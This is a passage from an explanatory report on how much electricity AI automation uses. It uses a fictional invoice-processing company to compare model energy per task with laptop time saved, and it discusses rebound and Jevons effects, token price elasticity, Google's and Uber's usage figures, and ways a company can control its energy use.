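| A share of all energy use in the US | 16,800 | 860 times |
| A share of home electricity in the US | 850 | 44 times |
| A share of home electricity in India | 66 | 3.4 times |
| A 30-watt laptop for 1.67 hours | 50 | 2.6 times |
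| The brain, at speaking speed | 0.8 | 0.04 times |

The ratio varies by a factor of about 20,000, although the page and the model stay the same. The laptop is the best of these measures for testing whether automation lowers electricity use, because someone might switch it off. Analysts can then add any lighting, heating or travel that automation would also reduce.

A 30-watt laptop uses one watt-hour every two minutes. A short chat answer uses about 0.34 Wh, so it saves electricity if it shortens the person's computer use by more than 41 seconds. Writing a full page without a model takes far longer than that, so using one could easily save electricity even if the person asks for ten drafts. An agent that uses 150 Wh, however, saves electricity only if it shortens laptop use by more than five hours.

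*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a literature review, provides a real case for this test. The researchers used Microsoft 365 Copilot to help extract data from other studies and estimated that this emitted about 39 kg of carbon dioxide. At average American emissions per kWh, that corresponds to about 100 kWh, enough to run a 30-watt laptop for about 3,400 hours. Copilot would have had to save them nearly two years of full-time work to reduce electricity use. The 39 kg could well be too high because it comes from general estimates of energy per token. The review also doesn't give a figure for doing the extraction by hand.

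### The invoice calculation

At the invented company, the model with a single final check saves 5.32 minutes of staff time per invoice. A 30-watt laptop uses about 2.7 Wh in that time, slightly less than the model's 2.9 Wh. Over a month, the clerks' laptops could use 27 kWh less, while the model uses 29 kWh. The result changes with what else the company counts:

| What the company switches off during the saved time | Electricity saved per invoice | Net saving after the model's 2.9 Wh |
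|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 Wh | −2.9 Wh |
| A 30-watt laptop | 2.7 Wh | −0.2 Wh |
| A 50-watt laptop | 4.4 Wh | 1.5 Wh |
| A 30-watt laptop and 200 watts of lighting, heating and cooling | 20.4 Wh | 17.5 Wh |

The 200 watts is only an example, and the 2.9 Wh is uncertain. Estimates for a single call range from 0.32 to 9.75 Wh, so the second and third rows could easily change sign. If an agent used 150 Wh per invoice, the company would use more electricity in every row.

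The first row may well be the most realistic. If the company fills the time clerks save with other work, their laptops stay on. That can pay off financially, but it doesn't save any office electricity. Laptops use less electricity only if people work fewer hours at a computer.

Savings on the building are even less certain. If the company needs five fewer clerks in an office of 1,000 people, it will still heat and light the same floors. It might save electricity later by renting a smaller office, but it would then have to show that it moved because of the model. Electricity meter readings are unlikely to reveal the saving. At 200 watts per person for 160 hours a month, the office would use 32,000 kWh, so a saving of 27 kWh would be less than 0.1% of the total and impossible to distinguish from the effect of a cold week.

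Commuting could matter much more than electricity. If five clerks each drove 20 kilometres a day in cars that emit 0.25 kg per kilometre, they would emit about 500 kg in a month with 20 working days. Generating the model's electricity emits 11 kg on the average American grid. But if the company lets the clerks go and they find other jobs, they will probably drive to those. The company could then report lower commuting emissions while total emissions stayed about the same.

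Where the electricity is used can also matter more than the small difference in quantity. If the clerks work in France and the data centre is in the United States, saving 27 kWh in the office avoids about 1.1 kg of emissions, while running the model produces 11 kg. If the clerks are in the United States and the data centre is in France, the office saving avoids about 10 kg and running the model produces 1.2 kg. The same automation can therefore raise or lower emissions depending on where the clerks and the data centre are, even if the clerks switch off their laptops in both cases.

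### Value per joule

Zeinali and colleagues tested AI models on 220 professional tasks and measured the electricity the models used. In *Joules-to-GDP*, they divide each model's net value by its energy use and calculate the hours of expert time saved per megajoule (MJ, about 278 Wh). The energy figures include failed attempts but exclude cooling and other building overhead.

The most valuable model, GLM 5.2, used 0.43 MJ per task, or about 119 Wh. It produced $168 of net value per megajoule and saved an average of 1.64 hours per task. A 30-watt laptop would use 49 Wh in that time, so the model used about 2.4 times as much electricity as it could have saved by reducing laptop use.

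A model has to save about 9.3 hours for each megajoule it uses to break even on energy with a 30-watt laptop. GLM 5.2 averaged 3.8 hours per megajoule and exceeded 9.3 in only five of the 44 occupations.

| Occupation | Hours saved per megajoule | Laptop electricity saved for every 100 Wh the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers | 24.7 | 267 Wh |
| Editors | 10.5 | 113 Wh |
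| Software developers | 7.3 | 79 Wh |
| Average for all tasks | 3.8 | 41 Wh |
| Customer service representatives | 2.1 | 23 Wh |
| Order clerks | 0.8 | 9 Wh |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.5 | 6 Wh |

Each occupation had only five tasks, so a single success or failure can change its row considerably. Still, the model did badly on the work closest to invoice processing. It matched the expert on only two of the five accounting tasks and one of the five order-clerk tasks, and it used electricity on the failures too.

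A smaller model can use less energy than it saves. Gemma 4 31B used about 27 Wh per task and saved just over an hour of laptop use, or roughly 32 Wh. Ten minutes of human review on the same laptop would cancel the difference. Energy use also depends on the hardware. Zeinali and colleagues ran another model on eight accelerators instead of one, which cut the average completion time by 22% but used 3.24 times the energy, with almost the same value.

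Repeating tasks also took a lot of energy. When GLM 5.2 made four attempts at each task and received credit if any succeeded, the value of its output rose by 26%, but its energy use roughly quadrupled, so its net value fell from $168 to $49 per megajoule. To achieve even that, a company would need a reliable way to identify the successful attempt.

All these results compare the model with experts working without AI. When the comparison is with experts who used AI, GLM 5.2's net value is 70% lower, at $50 per megajoule, and it saves 65% less time. Reduced laptop use could then save only about 14 Wh for every 100 Wh the model used. However, those experts used Claude in a chat window, which also takes electricity. The measured energy doesn't include that electricity, which a full comparison would add to the baseline.

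Value per joule can't show an environmental saving. It measures value in wages, so it can rise without any change in energy use. When Zeinali and colleagues used mean wages instead of median wages, GLM 5.2's result rose from $168 to $195 per megajoule, although the model had done the same work with the same electricity. The measure also leaves out the electricity the expert would have used, so it has no energy baseline for calculating a saving.

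Value per joule is more useful for deciding how to use a limited supply of power. If a data centre can't get a larger grid connection, its owner could use the measure to choose which tasks and models to run first. But if a company doubles the tasks it gives GLM 5.2 from 1,000 to 2,000 a month, value per joule stays the same while electricity use rises from 119 to 238 kWh.

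## When cheaper processing leads to more processing

If a new model needs half as much electricity to read an invoice, the fictional company can halve the electricity it uses on invoices, or it can have the model read more documents or read each one twice. The *rebound effect* is the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper or more efficient, and it offsets part or all of the saving. If the extra use exceeds the saving, total use rises, which is called the *Jevons paradox*. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this in 1865, when more efficient steam engines had made coal attractive for more purposes. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his rule that "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption".

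### How much extra use cancels a saving

The calculation starts from a simple identity:

total energy = energy per case × number of cases

If the energy used per case falls by half, doubling the number of cases cancels the saving. After a 90% fall, it takes ten times as many cases.

How much use grows depends largely on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose this elasticity is a constant, ε, and the price falls in the same proportion as the energy per case. The number of cases is then proportional to (energy per case)^(−ε), which gives:

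total energy ∝ (energy per case)^(1 − ε)

When ε is 1, the exponent is zero and the efficiency gain saves nothing. Below 1, it saves something, and above 1, total energy rises. The invented company's model uses 29 kWh a month on 10,000 invoices, so halving the energy per invoice should save 14.5 kWh. If the company could find more documents to process, the results would be:

| Elasticity | Documents per month | Electricity per month | Share of the expected saving lost |
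|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 14.5 kWh | 0% |
| 0.5 | 14,142 | 20.5 kWh | 41% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 29.0 kWh | 100% |
| 1.5 | 28,284 | 41.0 kWh | 183% |

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: an efficiency gain and elastic demand for computing. Strictly speaking, demand is elastic only when its elasticity, ε, is above 1, which is the condition for the Jevons paradox. When ε is between 0 and 1, increased use still cancels part of the saving.

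The price often falls by much less than the energy per case, because electricity is a small part of the price. At $0.10 per kWh, 2.9 Wh costs about $0.0003, or 0.3% of the $0.10 the company pays for a model call. Halving only the electricity would lower the price by about 0.15%, which would lead hardly anyone to use the model more. Better cooling in a data centre should therefore cause little rebound. A faster chip or a smaller model can cause much more rebound, because it also saves time on expensive hardware.

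The company's other costs weaken the response further. Even if model calls were free, the cost of a completed invoice would fall only from $7.83 to $7.73, and the company would still receive the same 10,000 invoices.

### More cases, more calls, or other spending

A fixed number of invoices doesn't rule out a rebound, because the company can use more model calls on each one:

total energy = energy per call × calls per case × number of cases

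Suppose the energy per call halves. The company then adds a second call to check the first, and also has the model read 5,000 supplier e-mails a month.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per call | 2.9 Wh | 1.45 Wh |
| Calls per document | 1 | 2 |
| Documents per month | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Total electricity per month | 29 kWh | 43.5 kWh |

If a company halves the electricity used per AI call but makes three times as many calls, its total electricity use for those calls rises by 50%. The extra calls may be worth it if they catch expensive errors or release delayed payments, but the company can't report the efficiency gain as a reduction in its electricity use.

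The company can also spend its savings on something else that takes energy, which *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls an indirect rebound. The amount of energy depends heavily on what the company buys. *Watts and Bots* (Harding and Moreno-Cruz, 2024) gives the energy used per dollar of output in different US industries. At those rates, spending the company's $1,725 monthly gain in the motor trade would use about 260 kWh of energy of all kinds, nine times the model's electricity. Spending it in publishing would use about 5 kWh. If the gain comes from paying clerks for fewer hours, part of this isn't new energy use, because the clerks have less to spend.

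### Google's total electricity use

Google's total electricity use kept rising even as the energy needed for its median text prompt fell by a factor of 33. Its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024, according to SDG News' *Google’s 2025 Environmental Report Reveals AI-Driven Climate Impact Amid Soaring Energy Demand* (2025). S&P Global (2026) reports that their use rose another 38.4% in 2025 to 42 terawatt-hours (TWh; 1 TWh is a billion kWh), more than double their 2022 use.

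These figures cover different things, so they are weaker evidence of the Jevons paradox than they appear. New Project Media's *ORIGINATION* gives the increase in electricity use in 2025 as 11.8 TWh. At the median of 0.24 Wh per prompt, using that much would take an extra 135 billion prompts a day, about 16 for every person on Earth. The mean prompt may well use more than the median, but even at ten times as much, the increase would require more than 13 billion extra prompts a day. Most of the added electricity therefore probably went to other work, such as training models, serving cloud customers and running Google's other products.

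A rising total also doesn't prove a rebound, since use might have grown without the efficiency gain. If a median prompt took 33 times the energy, or about 8 Wh, Google might not have offered so many free prompts. In that case, efficiency caused much of the growth in prompts. Or Google might have built the same data centres and served fewer prompts. If a company builds all the data centres it can finance and connect to the grid, greater efficiency mostly lets it do more work with the same electricity.

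### Token use at Uber

A similar story about the ride-hailing company Uber rests on misattributed figures. Panigrahy and colleagues write that Uber's price per token halved in a year while its token use grew by 450%. The figures come from a brief by the consultancy Bain, which describes companies' AI use in general and doesn't mention Uber. Bain wrote that token use "grew by 4.5 times" between December 2024 and December 2025, which Rogelberg (2026) reported as growth of 450% in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*.

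With the price halved, spending more than doubled under either wording. If use rose to 4.5 times its old level, spending rose to 2.25 times its old level. If use grew by 450%, to 5.5 times its old level, spending rose to 2.75 times. The first is the more natural reading of the original.

Bain gives three reasons. Companies switch to the newest model instead of paying less for the old one, agents use more tokens per query, and teams that find an agent useful give it more kinds of work. All three could raise electricity use as well as spending, though the token figures can't show by how much. A provider can lower its price by accepting a smaller profit, which saves no energy.

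Uber's own figures are less dramatic. In *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, Uber engineer Medisetty (2026) reports that weekly users of AI agents grew sevenfold between February and August 2026, and weekly requests 9.4-fold. Total spending had been roughly stable since April. With the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak. Comparing the growth in requests since February with the stable spending since April would exaggerate the improvement, because spending had already risen sharply before April. Uber had used up its annual AI budget within months.

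Electricity use can rise even when spending is stable. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Uber's technology chief did not say whether the company was using more computing than earlier in the year. Uber had also capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee for each AI coding tool, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Willison (2026) in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*. Total token use can still grow under such a cap. If an employee always spends the full $1,500 and the price per token halves, token use doubles, as it would with an elasticity of 1.

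### How demand for models responds to price

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) measured the response to price directly in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to models from many providers. Several providers often sell the same open model at different prices, so the researchers could compare how many tokens each provider sold as prices changed, across 32,539 daily observations.

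| What the comparison holds constant | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 |
| Each provider's version of the model, and each model's demand on that date | 1.11 |

The first estimate is too low because better models tend to cost more and attract more use. The third largely avoids this problem, since it compares prices for the same model on the same day and accounts for lasting differences between providers. Its standard error is 0.22, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5, so the data can't show whether even this elasticity is above 1.

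A price cut raises sales less across the whole market than for the provider that makes it, because much of that provider's gain comes from its competitors. Suppose two providers each sell 100 million tokens a day of the same model. One cuts its price by 10%, and its sales rise to 111 million. If 8 million of the extra tokens come from the other provider's customers, total sales rise only from 200 to 203 million, or 1.5%. The average price has fallen by about 5%, so the market elasticity is roughly 0.3, compared with 1.1 for the provider that cut its price. The 8 million tokens that changed provider have little effect on electricity use unless one provider's machines are more efficient.

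A price cut for one model may also attract many users who would otherwise have paid for another. OpenRouter's software can choose the provider automatically, partly by price, so some of the measured response doesn't come from customers' decisions.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, but they leave the long run open. A company doesn't redesign its invoice process as soon as tokens get cheaper, but it might after prices have fallen for two years. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price OpenRouter customers paid per token stayed fairly stable during 2025. Customers used much of the gain to switch to better models instead of paying less.

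The elasticity also gives a rough check on Bain's figures. At 1.11, halving the price would multiply token use by about 2.2. Bain found that it rose to 4.5 times its earlier level, so at least half of the increase must have another explanation, such as more capable models or companies learning how to use them.

### Is efficiency enough?

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue against assuming that more efficient AI will reduce environmental harm. Efficiency lowers costs, which encourages more use and new products. People may then need new devices for those products, or use the time and money they save to shop and travel. Luccioni and colleagues also describe economy-wide effects, which are especially hard to predict for a technology with as many uses as electricity or the internet. In their view, the outcome depends on business incentives,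 regulation and social habits as well as engineering.

Much of their evidence shows growth alongside efficiency gains but doesn't isolate what caused the growth. For example, the chip company Nvidia shipped 3.7 million graphics processors in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although the hardware had become more efficient. It might have sold nearly as many without the efficiency gains, because demand for AI was growing anyway. They also acknowledge that early forecasts of runaway electricity use during the dot-com boom proved wrong, partly because forecasters had not allowed for large improvements in data centres. Their more limited claim, that an efficiency gain doesn't guarantee lower total resource use, is hard to dispute.

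The strongest reply is that AI uses a small share of the world's electricity and its emissions can fall. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to an IEA estimate that Bahi cites. The research company Gartner expects servers designed for AI to account for 31% of data-centre electricity in 2026. Applying that share to the 2024 figure would put AI at about half a percent of world electricity. A data centre can also switch to wind, solar or nuclear power without changing its computers. Garland and Heneghan, who warn that typical figures understate AI's electricity use, also say their results are no reason to avoid AI.

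Google's experience partly supports this reply. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* reports that the company's operational emissions fell by 2% in 2025, although its electricity use rose by 37%. The emissions figure presumably includes credit for the clean energy Google bought. But supplier emissions, which make up around 80% of Google's total, rose by 25%, partly because of data-centre construction. Google says its AI expansion is "currently accelerating faster than the grid is decarbonizing".

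Electricity use that is a small share of the world total can also be a large share in some places. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and a forecast in Bahi's database puts their share at 6.7% to 12% in 2028. The reply is therefore convincing about AI's present share of world electricity, but less convincing about rapid growth in places where new clean power and grid connections take years to build.

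### Energy used by a larger economy

AI can also raise energy use by helping companies produce more. Harding and Moreno-Cruz estimated this effect for the United States. They started with experts' judgements of how far AI could help with 19,265 tasks, then averaged these across occupations and 55 industries. They assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of the exposed tasks and would save 27% of the labour cost on those. Multiplying the two gives a saving of 6.2% on exposed work. Each industry's output then rises with its productivity, and its energy use rises in proportion:

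extra energy = extra output × energy per dollar of output

The total is 28 petajoules (7.8 TWh) a year, or about 0.03% of US energy use. If companies instead automated half of the exposed tasks and saved half the labour cost on each, the same formula would give about 113 petajoules, still only around 0.1%.

The paper's energy data come from 2014, before the current AI boom, so its estimate can't include much of the electricity that generative models now use. Electricity use at Google's data centres alone rose by more than 7.8 TWh in 2025, though they are spread around the world and don't run only AI. Education accounts for 12.5 of the 28 petajoules because in the data it uses 30 times as much energy per dollar as the motor trade, which seems doubtful for classrooms and offices. Georgia Tech's *AI Increases Productivity, And That Comes With Energy Costs* (2025) adds that the researchers assumed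 industries would stay about the same size and left out new kinds of work and energy-saving inventions. Google helped fund the research but had no role in the analysis.

Even so, the result is a useful check on claims that small office savings will cause a huge rise in energy use through economic growth. A much larger effect requires much more growth. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* projects a 23% rise in annual emissions by 2100 in a scenario where AI affects growth for decades, while Harding and Moreno-Cruz estimate the effect of one limited gain in today's economy.

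### The unknown share of business automation

In its latest figures, the IEA estimates that data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use 1,000 TWh in 2030, which is growth of about 16% a year. Its earlier projection was slightly lower, at 945 TWh. Gartner's estimate for 2025 is lower than the IEA's, at 447 TWh, but it expects more than 1,200 TWh by 2030.

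None of these totals shows how much electricity companies use to automate their processes. The same data centre may stream films, store photographs, train a model and read invoices. Even a provider that meters its AI machines separately can't easily tell whether a clerk uploaded a supplier's letter for work or a student uploaded a letter to translate. Some companies also run models on their own computers. Anyone estimating the electricity used for automation would also have to decide how much of the energy for training a model to assign to each invoice it reads.

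Counting cases wouldn't be enough to estimate business automation's share of data-centre electricity either, because that share could be negligible or substantial depending on how companies do the work. Suppose the world's companies automated a billion cases a day. At 2.9 Wh each, these would use about 1.1 TWh a year, or 0.2% of data-centre electricity in 2025. If agents used 150 Wh on each, the total would be about 55 TWh, or 11%.

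Future growth is uncertain for the same reason. Garland and Heneghan find that AI electricity demand could rise more than tenfold by 2030 as more people use AI, each request needs more computing and each task leads to more model calls. These three factors multiply, so demand would rise tenfold if each slightly more than doubled.

### What a company can control

A company can't set the world's electricity use, but it can control its own model calls. Medisetty breaks Uber's spending on agents into six terms:

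spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

Replacing the price per token with the energy per token gives a formula for electricity use. Uber wants the number of users and sessions to grow, so it tries to reduce the other terms. Its engineers' main agent plans a task and by default passes well-defined parts to cheaper models. Uber also has a script fetch long data tables and give the model only a summary. In one test, this reduced the number of tokens used for a database query from 1.4 million to 900. The invoice company could similarly use ordinary software to find the relevant order lines before calling the model.

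Switching to smaller models can save more energy than a large increase in use adds. Bain reports that the telecoms company AT&T cut costs by 90% and tripled the amount of work its system could handle by sending tasks to smaller, specialised models. If the energy per task also fell by 90% and AT&T used all the extra capacity, the system's total electricity use would fall by 70%.

Retries need a limit, because a failed attempt uses about as much energy as a successful one. Suppose the invoice company gives an agent the 975 invoices that a single model call gets wrong, and the agent fails on 195 of them. Allowing four more attempts on each would add 117 kWh a month, raising the total from 175 to 292 kWh. Since retrying an unreadable scan doesn't help, the company could allow a second attempt only when something has changed, such as the arrival of a better scan. Panigrahy and colleagues also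 suggest setting an energy budget for each goal while the agent is running.

The company should report its total electricity use alongside energy per call, calls per case and the number of cases. Garland and Heneghan sensibly recommend aiming for more useful output per unit of energy, but that ratio can improve while the total rises. If the company also wants to limit the total, it can set an annual limit in kWh. Until its provider publishes good energy figures, it can limit tokens instead, with separate limits for large and small models. A limit in dollars is weaker because the company can use more tokens every time the price falls.
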